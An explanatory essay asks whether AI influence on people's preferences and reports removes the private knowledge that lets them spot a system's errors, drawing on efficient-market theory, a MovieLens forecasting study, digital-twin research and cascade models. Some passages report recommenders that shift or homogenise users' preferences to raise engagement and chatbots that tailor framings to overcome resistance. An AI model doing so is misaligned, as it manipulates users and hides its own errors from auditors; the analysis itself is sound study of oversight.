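# Does AI influence on people's preferences remove what people know and the AI does not?

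## What could people know that a very capable AI system does not?

Many AI systems work by predicting what people want. A recommender system ranks films, songs or news stories by how much a user will probably like them, and developers train chatbots to produce answers that people approve of. People often have evidence about their own wants that the system lacks. They know how a trailer made them feel, or that they are tired of a genre they used to watch every week. This evidence could improve the system's predictions, and it lets people notice when a prediction is wrong. But the system's output can also change what people want, or what they say they want, and it is unclear how much of this evidence people still have after that.

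Finance has the clearest vocabulary for this problem, as economists have argued for decades about whether anyone can estimate an asset's value more accurately than its market price.

### Market prices and inside information

The efficient market hypothesis states that the price of a security, such as a company's shares, reflects all available information about its future value. Competition among traders brings this about. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* describes how a trader who sees a sign of high future value that is not yet in the price will buy, and how traders like her bid the price up until it fully reflects the sign. An efficient price can still be badly wrong. It is efficient because nobody can tell beforehand, from the available information alone, whether it is too high or too low.

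How well market prices reflect information depends on which information is meant. *Efficient Capital Markets* (Fama, 1970) reviews the evidence on three forms of the efficient market hypothesis. The weak form covers only past prices, and if it holds, nobody can earn excess profits by studying price charts. The semi-strong form adds other public information, such as earnings announcements and stock splits. The strong form covers all information, including what only a company's officers know.

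Fama defined "reflect" precisely. Let Φ be a body of information, and let z be the return a share actually earns minus the return that a model of market equilibrium predicts from Φ. The market is efficient with respect to Φ if E[z | Φ] = 0, so someone who holds only Φ should expect z to average zero. The three forms of efficiency share this equation and differ only in how much information Φ includes.

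By 1970, tests had largely supported the weak and semi-strong forms. One study in Fama's review followed 940 stock splits, most of which were followed by larger dividend increases than the market average. Prices already reflected the expected increases by the end of the month of the split, and on average they hardly moved afterwards. The strong form had less support. Specialists, the dealers who kept the order books on the New York Stock Exchange, profited from orders that other traders could not see. Corporate insiders also had an advantage. When someone sold a large block of shares, the price fell most if the seller was the company itself or one of its officers.

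Insider profits are not evidence against the weak or the semi-strong form, because both concern information that outsiders also have. A price can fully reflect every public document and still look too high to a finance director who has seen next quarter's figures. Fama returned to the subject two decades later in *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), where he called the extreme version of the hypothesis "surely false" because information and trading always cost something. He also renamed strong-form tests "tests for private information".

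Information that let traders beat the market price seemed to be rare. In Michael Jensen's study of 115 mutual funds from 1955 to 1964, which Fama discussed at length in 1970, professional managers showed no sign of having any, despite their contacts and research. Stock exchange specialists and company officers did beat the price, but their positions gave them access to such information, which explains their success without assuming that they reasoned better than other traders.

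### Epistemic efficiency

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, applied this idea about prices to AI systems. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict which way its estimates will err.

The entry's example is the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. Even a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, could not give the exact number, so its estimate will be off. Yet it would be odd for a person to expect the estimate to be 10% too high, because the system could follow the same reasoning and would already have corrected for it. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a later version in which advanced aliens estimate the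 number of atoms in the Sun. A human might expect the aliens to guess low because they will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are, but the aliens can think of that too.

A small lead in skill is not enough for efficiency. A chess player who is moderately better than you will usually win, but will sometimes make blunders that you correctly recognise. But an ordinary player who thinks a move by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen is bad should doubt her own analysis first.

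The hydrogen argument is about reasoning, and it gives no support where only one side has the evidence. Suppose someone has just counted the coins in her pocket, and a superintelligence that has observed nothing relevant to them guesses the total. She can tell whether the guess is too high or too low, and no amount of reasoning would have led the system to the right number. This is a counterexample to a general proof, offered in a reader's comment under the Arbital entry, that superintelligences are efficient at every task. The proof assumes that such a system would correct any bias it knew about, and that it is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. The second premise is false here, because she can predict the system's error from her count.

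A strong form of epistemic efficiency would hold that even evidence of this sort gives a person no advantage over the system. Let Y be the true quantity, A the system's estimate, I the evidence available to the system, and S the evidence that only the person has. The hydrogen argument supports the claim that E[Y − A | I] = 0, so nobody can predict the direction of the error from the system's own evidence. The strong form requires E[Y − A | I, S] = 0, whatever S turns out to be. Getting from the first equation to the second requires assuming that the system either observes S or can infer from its records everything in S that bears on Y. Greater intelligence helps with that inference only as far as the records contain some trace of S.

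### A film recommender and its user

A person's own wants are the natural place to look for inside information, because she has her reactions first and many of them leave no record. Take Ruth, who uses a film site like MovieLens, a non-commercial recommender that a research lab at the University of Minnesota runs. Members rate films from half a star to five stars. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, treat a member's eventual rating as a sum of four parts:

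rating = common appeal of the film + the member's generosity with stars + personal match between member and film + noise of the occasion

The noise includes the viewer's mood, the company and the evening, and no forecast made before the viewing can anticipate it. A recommender can estimate a film's appeal precisely if many people have rated it, and how generously a member rates if she has a long history on the site. It also estimates the match between member and film from her ratings of similar films and from other members' tastes, but it captures only the part that has already shown up in ratings. Ruth knows some of the rest. She may love a director whose films she has never rated, or a friend whose taste she trusts may have talked her out of watching the film.

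Suppose that a new historical drama has a common appeal of 3.8 stars and that Ruth rates films 0.3 lower than most people do. Her past ratings of slow dramas suggest a match of +0.5, so the system predicts 4.0. But the trailer bored her. She also cannot stand the lead actor, which lowers her rating by a full star, and nothing in her past ratings shows this. Ignoring noise, she will rate the film 3.0.

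Ruth's reaction to the trailer is her *private signal*, evidence that she has and the system does not. The 4.0 is the *system's estimate*, the A of the formulas above. Her *report* is whatever she says or does that others can observe, such as a rating, a vote or a choice. The *system's error* is the gap between its estimate and the standard people judge it by. If the standard is Ruth's actual liking, the error here is one star. Her *information advantage* is how much adding her private signal would improve the system's estimate.

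Ruth may know things the system does not and still predict her own ratings less accurately than it does, because people often misjudge how much they will enjoy things. Her guess can still improve the system's estimate as long as her mistakes differ from the system's. On MovieLens, Chen and colleagues found that members' guesses predicted their later ratings more accurately than the recommenders did and also improved the machine forecasts.

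Ruth's case differs from a corporate insider's in two ways. An insider has a reason to trade on what he knows, and his trades help the price reflect it, whereas Ruth gains little by telling the site about the trailer. When MovieLens asked its members how they expected to rate films they had not seen, they left 98.8% of about three million prompts unanswered, so information like hers can stay private for a long time. A recommender can also change how much someone likes the film whose rating it predicts, whereas a share price seldom changes the sales figures behind it.

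### Two ways to close the gap

*Influence* is any effect of the system's output on a person's report, evidence or preferences, intended or not. Persuasion works through arguments and appeals, as when a chatbot tells Ruth that the film rewards patience. Recommendation selects which films she comes across and in what order. Framing changes how a film is described, for example by calling it "contemplative" instead of "slow". A single system can do all three, and information about the user makes it more effective. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model with a good grasp of someone's values and biases could also pick the arguments and framings most likely to overcome that person's resistance.

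Ruth could lose her advantage because the system learns what she knows. If she gives low ratings to three other films with the same actor, the system detects the pattern and lowers its estimate to 3.0. She could also lose it because the system changes what she likes. After months of seeing slow dramas at the top of her home page, she might come to enjoy them, including the actor, and like the film at 4.0, as the system predicted. That would be a *preference shift*, a change in what she wants rather than in what she reports. It is easy to confuse with a change only in what she reports, which happens if Ruth sees the predicted 4.0 beside the title and enters 4.0 herself, though she liked the film no better than 3.0.

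| | System's estimate | Ruth's liking | Ruth's report | System's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The system learns her signal | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Her preference shifts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Only her report moves | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

The zero in the third row takes Ruth's new taste as the standard, which is open to dispute. A bigger problem is that the site has no record of what she actually likes, only estimates and reports, and these agree perfectly in all of the last three rows. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes this difficulty for any recommender that keeps learning from behaviour: the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed, or the system may have taught them to act in ways that raise its score. Chatbots have the same problem.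 *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a user's next prompt may partly reflect the assistant's earlier replies. Repeated requests for the same kind of thing are therefore weak evidence of a fixed taste.

Preferences can shift without anyone wanting them to. In an example from *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment shows more and more short, highly stimulating content, and its users may gradually lose interest in longer works. A system can also have an incentive to shift preferences, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observed in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, so a system optimised for long-run engagement does better if its users come to have the easier ones. When they simulated users, such a system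 drove everyone's preferences to the same point, while the preferences of users who got random recommendations stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. The researchers noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Influence can make human judgment useless for finding the system's errors even when it doesn't remove the private signal. In the last row of the table, Ruth still knows that the film bored her, but her rating doesn't show it. An auditor who has only her 4.0 will find no error to report. If her rating had moved only halfway, to 3.5, it would still have shown the auditor that the system's estimate was too high.

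## How much more do people know about their own tastes than a system does?

The example assumed that Ruth's dislike of one actor was worth a full star. How much real people know about their own tastes beyond what a system can infer is an empirical question. If they know very little beyond that, there is little for AI influence to remove.

### Local knowledge against statistics

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much of the knowledge behind economic decisions concerns particular circumstances and is scattered among individuals, and that no central authority can collect all of it. Chen and colleagues apply this argument to recommenders, which pool the behaviour of huge numbers of people but miss reactions that people don't report, such as Ruth's to the trailer.

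The opposing view is that statistics from many people predict someone's reactions better than individual judgment does, and that asking that person adds little. Chen and colleagues summarise the evidence for this view. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015) found that models built from Facebook Likes estimated people's personalities more accurately than their friends and spouses did. Yeomans and colleagues (2019) found that recommender systems predicted which jokes a person would find funny more accurately than friends and family did. Krishnan and colleagues (2008) asked active MovieLens members to predict another member's ratings from that member's profile, and the algorithm was more accurate on average.

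In all three studies people were predicting somebody else, so the results are weak evidence about what someone knows about herself. An experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2009) is more relevant because people predicted their own enjoyment of a future event. They were more accurate when they knew only how a stranger had reacted to it than when they had information about the event itself, although they believed the information about the event would help them more. A recommender similarly predicts Ruth's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. She has an information advantage over it to the extent that her own expectation would improve a forecast already based on other people's reactions. The experiment doesn't show whether it would, because people used either the stranger's reaction or the information about the event, not both.

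### The MovieLens test

Chen and colleagues measured the improvement with data from a prompt on the MovieLens homepage, described in *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024). The prompt showed each member eight films at a time: three from a broad pool, four from the recommender's top hundred for that member, and one recent release. Members who had not seen a film said how many stars they expected to give it and how sure they were.

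Between March 2023 and May 2024, members made 26,020 such guesses. Chen and colleagues found 551 guesses, from 277 members, that the member had followed with a rating at least a day later. They required the one-day gap because many members rated a film within half an hour of saying they had not seen it, presumably after realising that they had. The typical rating in the sample came 58 days after the guess.

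The researchers compared the guesses with four machine forecasts. The first was MovieLens's own prediction. The second, matrix factorisation, describes each member and each film by a list of 64 numbers and predicts a high rating when the two lists fit together. The third, an item-neighbourhood model, predicts from the member's ratings of the 20 most similar films. The fourth, a "stacked" model, combines all the machine forecasts with other facts, such as the film's age and how often the member rates films in its genres. The researchers trained their recommenders on up to 33 million ratings, including every rating the member had made before the guess.

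| Forecast | Correlation with the later rating | Correlation beyond the averages | Average miss (stars) | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Stacked model | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Item neighbourhood | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's prediction | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 56% |

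A correlation of 1 means the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 means they are unrelated. The members' guesses had the highest correlation, but it was below 0.86, the figure for how steady members' tastes are. That figure is the correlation between the two ratings when members rated the same film twice, typically three years apart.

The recommender usually has better evidence of a film's general appeal than members can get from reviews and word of mouth, so the members' lead should come from knowing how well a film suits them personally. To test this, Chen and colleagues took both the forecasts and the later ratings and subtracted what the member's and the film's average ratings would predict, which leaves mostly personal match and noise. As the column "beyond the averages" shows, what remained of the members' guesses still correlated 0.63 with what remained of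 their ratings, compared with 0.47 for the best machine.

Adding the guess to the stacked model as one more input cut its mean squared error, the average of its squared prediction errors, from 0.92 to 0.69, or by 26%. The share of the variation in ratings that the model explained rose from 34% to 51%. Adding all the machine information to the guess and the member's certainty cut the error by only about 0.05, which could be chance.

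The 26% is the most direct estimate so far of an information advantage about taste. It may understate what members knew, because a single star rating conveys little of why someone expects to like a film. It may also overstate their self-knowledge, since some of what a guess adds could be public information about the film, such as its reviews, that the machine forecasts lacked.

A platform cannot collect this knowledge once and reuse it, because what Ruth can tell the site about this year's historical drama is mostly about that drama. Most members in the sample had already made guesses about other films, typically 11. Chen and colleagues tried using these earlier guesses in place of the guess about the current film, giving more weight to those about similar films, and found no detectable gain. Adding the guess about the current film still cut the error substantially.

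### Where the machines catch up

MovieLens's own score of 0.34 exaggerates the gap, so the trained recommenders are a fairer comparison. Of the 551 films, 445 came from MovieLens's top hundred recommendations for that member, and it had predicted similarly high ratings for nearly all of them, which made them hard to tell apart. Among films from the broad pool, its predictions correlated 0.54 with later ratings, though the members' guesses still reached 0.84.

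The members' lead over those machines is uncertain when the task is to rank one person's films. The members' 72% is not statistically distinguishable from the machines' 64% to 67%, and it comes from the 77 members who later gave at least two films different ratings. When at least ninety days had passed between guess and rating, the two trained recommenders ranked films better than the members did, but only 27 members were in that comparison.

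The members' lead over the machines disappears on old and popular films. In 238 cases, a member said she had not seen a film that she had rated at least a month earlier, and typically more than four years earlier. The members' guesses correlated 0.67 with the forgotten ratings, and the machines' predictions correlated 0.69 to 0.73. MovieLens's own prediction may have drawn on the forgotten rating, but the trained models did not. A typical film in this group had about 19,000 ratings, twice as many as in the main sample, and a typical member had rated nearly 2,000 films. In the main sample, the members did best on films with little data. For the third of films with the fewest ratings, their guesses correlated 0.65 with the outcome, compared with 0.41 for matrix factorisation.

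Members could not have rated the forgotten films to match their guesses, because they had rated those films before they guessed. They also did not simply copy the site's displayed predictions, which can pull ratings towards themselves. Their guesses matched the prediction 14.9% of the time, compared with the 13.1% that random pairing would have produced.

Selection is a more serious problem, because only 2.1% of the guesses led to a usable rating. Members later rated about one in ten of the films they expected to give five stars, but fewer than one in a hundred of those they expected to give one. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of guesses that rarely led to a rating, the members' lead grew slightly. This correction works only if the variables they recorded account for why some films were rated and others were not. The members were also film enthusiasts who had chosen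 to answer, and people with less practice at rating films may be worse at predicting their own ratings.

### Language models that imitate one person

Chen and colleagues did not test recommenders built on language models, which can use evidence that tables of ratings lack, such as people's descriptions of themselves. The closest tests come from research on "digital twins", in which researchers give a language model a long record of one person, have it answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own.

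Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report the results most favourable to AI in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since rerun their study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour interview with an AI voice interviewer and a set of surveys and economic games. They tested whether the model could pick each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes and circumstances. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. A model with only the person's demographic details was right 60.4% of the time, but with the interview and the other survey answers it was right 72.8% of the time. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The interview and survey answers therefore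 closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of choosing the most common answer and the participants' own consistency.

In five economic games played for real money, the records did not help. The simulations missed people's choices by about as much as a forecast that everyone would make the average choice.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results from new questions. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 74.8%, only slightly more than that of a model with only demographic details (74.6%) or one with no information about the person (73.4%). Random answers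 scored 62.9%.

These figures show that average accuracy can be misleading. If most people answer a question similarly, a model can score well by giving that answer for everyone. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that randomly shuffling simulated answers among the participants would not change the average or the effect of an experiment. In their tests, digital twins could reproduce average effects while carrying little information about which individuals differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports the same for personality questionnaires, where many models stayed close to the population average.

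Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured what the models miss. They used a survey in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, to separate each person's deviation from the average answer into stable differences and noise. The average answer, stable differences and noise correspond closely to the parts of a film rating, with the average answer corresponding to common appeal.

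| Part of a person's deviation from the average answer | Counterpart in a film rating | Share of the variation | How much of it the model recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable across all questions | Generosity with stars | 6.4% | about a third |
| Stable but specific to the question | Personal match | 54.8% | about a tenth |
| Changes between occasions | Noise | 38.8% | unpredictable |

Most of the difference between people's answers is thus stable and tied to the particular question. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this difference, while the model recovered very little. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the language model.

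Park and colleagues' simulations clearly beat the comparable baseline, probably because their questions were closer to the information the model had. They had removed near-duplicates, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one question in ten and grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found a similar contrast within a single dataset, where their model captured far more of people's individual differences on questions about support for policies than on other questions. Using a newer model explains less of the gap, since GPT-4o, released in 2024, was only about four points less accurate than Opus 5.5 on Park and colleagues' survey.

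Ruth can be wrong about how much she will enjoy a film, but when a survey asks for her opinion, her answer is the standard for judging the system's prediction. Asking her again shows only how consistent her answers are. The surveys therefore measure how well a system can reconstruct a person's opinions, while the film study measures what her forecast adds to the system's.

### Is the advantage shrinking without any influence?

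On well-covered subjects, the gap between what people know about their own tastes and what a system knows is slowly narrowing. Park and colleagues gave a series of OpenAI models the same prompt and the same interviews with 50 participants. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol, accuracy rose by 5 points to 70%, closing about a third of the gap to the participants' own consistency of 80%. Some of this progress may come more from consistent answers than from insight into people. GPT-4o's answers varied more between runs than those of Opus 5.5, and the two models performed equally well on the survey once the researchers corrected for inconsistency in both people and models.

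There is less sign of progress on unfamiliar questions. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither did better than GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues found that newer models improved some measures without reliably reducing the number of real people a study needs. Nobody has yet repeated these tests with models from late 2026, so a large recent improvement could have gone unmeasured.

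Better records have improved predictions more than better models have. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing demographic details with interviews and surveys added 12.4 points, more than twice the gain from two generations of models. But returns diminish quickly. The model reached 67.1% with a random fifth of the interview and 69.4% with all of it. In the film study, adding each member's latest ratings raised the correlation for matrix factorisation from 0.42 to 0.54.

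The existing records also contain more information than language models extract from them. Ahn and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on other people's answers to the same questions, and it explained two to three times as much of the individual differences as the language model did. In the dataset where they could measure stable differences, the statistical model still left about three quarters of those differences unexplained.

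A system with enough data can therefore learn much of what people know about their settled tastes and general attitudes without changing anyone's mind. People still know substantially more than the system about their views on particular things they have not yet rated or discussed, and new films and questions keep adding to these. A platform could get much of this knowledge by asking, but it would have to ask about each film separately, and MovieLens members ignored nearly all of that site's prompts.

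## When does influence erase what a person's judgment says, and when does it only bias it?

Ruth's own view is 3.0 stars, and the site predicts 4.0. If the prediction pulls her rating only halfway, to 3.5, an auditor can still see that the prediction was too high. A simple model shows how strong the pull can get before her rating no longer shows anything about her own view.

### A model of an influenced report

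As before, let Y be how much Ruth will actually like a film and A the system's estimate. Then

Y = A + e

where e is the system's error. Suppose that e averages zero whatever A is, so that the system is efficient with respect to its own evidence. Suppose also that e has a variance of 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so the system typically misses by about one star. Ruth's private signal S is her own impression of the film, which differs from her true liking by a mistake u:

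S = A + e + u

Her mistake also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the system's error, so she is exactly as good a judge as the system. Her report R combines the two views:

R = (1 − w)S + wA + v

Here w is the *weight on advice*, which is how far her report moves from her own view toward the system's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between them. At w = 0 she ignores the system, and at w = 1 she repeats its estimate. The last term, v, is noise in her reporting, such as a slip or a passing mood, and has a variance of 0.25.

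Subtracting A from both sides gives the gap that the auditor can observe:

R − A = (1 − w)(e + u) + v

Influence shrinks the system's error and Ruth's own mistake by the same factor, but it leaves the reporting noise at full size.

Some experimental evidence supports a pull that grows in proportion to the gap. *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments on how a recommender's displayed rating affects people's own ratings, two of them using television programmes that participants had just watched. The viewers' ratings shifted towards the displayed rating, and the effect was linear over the range tested. It also depended on how reliable the recommender seemed, so w probably differs between systems and between users.

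Researchers can measure w by asking people for a view before and after they see the advice, then dividing how far their view moved by how far the advice was from their first view. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated weights of 0.65 for advice from a company's AI system, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert in a forecasting experiment. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the company's system runs from 0.42 to 0.79, and a different way of calculating the weight gave only 0.41 for the personal AI. A weight of about 0.5 is therefore realistic, while 0.8 would be high.

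### Bias alone loses nothing

Suppose there is no reporting noise. The observed gap is then (1 − w)(e + u), and an auditor who knows w can divide it by (1 − w) to get e + u, the gap she would have observed without the influence. If w is 0.8, Ruth's view of 3.0 becomes a report of 3.8, and the auditor divides the gap of −0.2 by 0.2 to recover the original −1.0. The same calculation works at w = 0.99. It fails only at w = 1, because every report then equals A and the gap is always zero.

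The auditor does need to know w, and she cannot work it out from the reports alone. Suppose a second system's error has a variance of only 0.04, and its users ignore its predictions and make mistakes of their own that also have a variance of 0.04. If the errors are normally distributed, the gaps between predictions and reports have exactly the same distribution as for the original system at w = 0.8. The second system is very accurate, while the original only looks that accurate because it influences the reports. To tell them apart, an auditor needs some reports that the system did not influence. Attempts to remove the influence from real ratings after the fact have largely failed.

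### Noise turns the bias into a loss

With reporting noise, influence destroys information well before w reaches 1. The share of the variance of the system's error that a report explains is the squared correlation between e and the observed gap. Their covariance is 1 − w, because e is the only thing they have in common, and the variance of the gap is 2(1 − w)² + 0.25. This gives

share explained = (1 − w)² / (2(1 − w)² + 0.25)

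| Weight on advice | Share of the system's error explained | Variance of the observed gap | Report's own mean squared error | Repeated reports needed to match one uninfluenced report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 | no number is enough |

If the auditor could see Ruth's private signal directly, it would explain half of the system's error. This half is her information advantage in the model. It is the same in every row, and only the part that reaches the auditor changes. The variances are round numbers for illustration, and real people may know less than Ruth does, because the comparable figure in the MovieLens test was 26%.

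The last column shows how many reports the auditor has to average to offset the noise her correction adds. Dividing by (1 − w) increases the noise in each report to v/(1 − w), which multiplies its variance by 1/(1 − w)². She needs 1/(1 − w)² reports to average the noise back down, which is 25 at w = 0.8. This assumes that she knows w and that the noise is independent from one report to the next. If Ruth always rounds up, averaging 25 ratings won't remove the error, because every rating contains it.

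Reports from different people help more, because each person's own mistakes average out too. At w = 0.8, about six people's reports contain as much information about a shared error as one uninfluenced report. But combining reports helps only with errors that affect everyone, such as an inflated estimate of a film's common appeal. If the system has misjudged how well a film suits Ruth in particular, other people's ratings will not reveal it.

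As w rises from 0 to 0.8, the variance of the gap between predictions and reports falls by 85%, from 2.25 to 0.33. A company that tracks this gap would conclude that its recommender had become far more accurate, although the variance of the true error is still 1.

Some influence still helps Ruth, because her report is closer to her true liking at w = 0.5 than at w = 0. When two judges are equally good and their mistakes are unrelated, averaging their judgments gives the most accurate result. But the auditor can learn less about the system's error from the report at w = 0.5. So a company could show that its users' judgments had become more accurate with AI help and still have lost part of its ability to find the AI's mistakes.

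This conflict gets worse as systems improve. Ruth's report is most accurate when the weight she gives the system equals the variance of her own error divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the system's error. If the variance of the system's error fell to 0.25 and hers stayed at 1, that weight would be 0.8. Her report would then explain only 3% of the system's remaining error, compared with 17% if she had reported her own view.

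### When the answer can only be yes or no

In the model, Ruth can report any number, but real scales are coarser. MovieLens accepts ratings only in half-star steps, so a report of 3.8 becomes 4.0 and the auditor sees no disagreement. At w = 0.8, Ruth's own view would have to differ from the prediction by more than 1.25 stars to change her rating.

A yes-or-no answer is the coarsest scale. Suppose an AI predicts whether Ruth will enjoy each of 1,000 films and is right 90% of the time. Her first impression is right 70% of the time, her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and she enjoys half of all films.

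| | AI right | AI wrong | Chance that the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's impression agrees with the AI | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| Ruth's impression disagrees | 270 | 70 | 21% |

If Ruth sees the AI's prediction before she votes and wants to be right as often as possible, she will follow it every time, because the AI has a 79% chance of being right even when her impression disagrees. Her votes are then right 90% of the time, up from 70%, but an auditor learns nothing from them, since she would have cast the same votes with no impressions of her own. The 100 errors are spread among 1,000 films, and her vote matches the AI's prediction on every film.

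If Ruth votes before she sees the AI's prediction, the auditor can check the 340 films on which she and the AI disagree and will find 70 of the 100 errors. Asking her for a probability also works, even after she has seen the prediction. If she is rational, she will say the AI is 95% likely to be right when her impression agrees with it and 79% likely when it doesn't, so her answer reveals her impression completely. A vote at that point wouldn't reveal it, because she would think the AI was probably right in both cases and vote with it.

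A vote can still reveal something if her evidence is sometimes very strong. Suppose her impressions are right 95% of the time for one film in five and about 64% of the time for the rest, so she is still right 70% of the time overall. She will overrule the AI when a strong impression contradicts it. This happens for 28 of the 1,000 films, and the AI is wrong about 19 of them. Her rare objections are worth checking, but she misses the AI's other 81 errors.

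Real people defer less than this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted someone's correct judgment, people kept their own view 80% of the time. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. This stubbornness made their decisions less accurate, because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but it preserved most of their correct objections. By these figures, the AI was wrong in about 38% of the initial disagreements and about 43% of those that remained after people saw its advice, so an objection that someone maintained was slightly better evidence of an AI error than an initial objection.

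### Information cascades

The economics paper *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes the same kind of loss in people who watch each other choose. In its example, 100 people arrive one after another at two neighbouring restaurants. Beforehand, everyone thinks restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private hint, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine hints favour B, but the first person to arrive has the one that favours A, and chooses A. The second person's hint cancels out the first person's, so she goes by the initial odds and also chooses A. Since she would have chosen A whatever her hint was, the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did, as does everyone after her. All 100 people end up in what is almost certainly the worse restaurant. If the second person had followed her own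 hint, the third would have learned what it was and chosen B, and so would everyone after.

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) named this pattern an informational cascade, in which a person's action does not depend on her private signal. In the paper's basic model, people choose in turn to adopt or reject something, and each has a private signal that is right with probability p. A cascade almost certainly starts eventually, usually after only a few people. The chance that it settles on the correct action is p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)). When p is 70%, that chance is about 75%, so a long line of people ends up only slightly more accurate than one person using her own signal.

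Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch also showed that if the person with the most accurate signal chooses first, everyone else follows immediately. An AI that answers before people vote takes the place of that first person. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the followers do better than they would in a cascade among themselves, but however many of them vote, they never do better than the AI. If nine people with 70% accurate signals voted independently, their majority alone would be right 90% of the time, and combining their votes with the AI's answer would do better still. But if they see the AI's answer first, all nine repeat it. This comparison applies to questions with one answer for everyone, such as whether a news story is true. It doesn't apply to Ruth's personal taste, because there are no other voters with signals about it.

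Cascades among equals are fragile because everyone knows that the crowd's choice rests on only one or two signals. A public hint weaker than a single person's signal can be enough to make people use their own signals again. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) shows that people can eventually learn the correct answer if each of them has some chance of following her own signal. That chance can be small and can shrink with each person, since the best chance for the person in position t falls in proportion to 1/t.

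The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to break a cascade behind it, because more people must openly disagree with the AI before anyone's vote shows what she thinks. If the AI is right 90% of the time and people 70%, two people must publicly reveal that their signals contradict the AI before a third with the same signal would vote against it. If the AI is right 99% of the time, five people must do so before a sixth would. These numbers follow from multiplying the odds of being right, which are 9 to 1 for the first AI, 99 to 1 for the second, and 7 to 3 for each person.

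A finer scale can prevent a cascade altogether. Lee (1993), in *On the convergence of informational cascades*, proved that when people have only a limited set of separate actions to choose from, it is always possible for them to get stuck on a wrong one. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, explains that whether a cascade can form depends on whether a person's action responds to small changes in her beliefs. If it always responds at least slightly, others can work out her signal from what she does, and no cascade forms. This is why others could work out Ruth's impression from her stated probability but not from her vote.

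A continuous scale is not enough to preserve what a person's judgment says if people have no reason to make small adjustments. In Banerjee's formal model, people can choose any point on a line, but only the exactly correct point earns a reward. It is therefore better to copy someone who may be right than to move slightly away from their choice. A rating scale could have the same defect if users got credit only for matching an official answer exactly.

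Adding options can even make a person's answer reveal less. In an example from the survey, the first person in line has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and her loss grows with the square of the distance between her answer and the truth. If she can answer only 0 or 1, she follows her signal and everyone learns it. If she can also answer ½, she picks that whatever her signal is. With the AI's advice, more options can help in Ruth's case. If she picks the option closest to her probability from 0, ½ and 1, she answers 1 at both 79% and 95%. If the options are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, she answers ⅔ at 79% and 1 at 95%.

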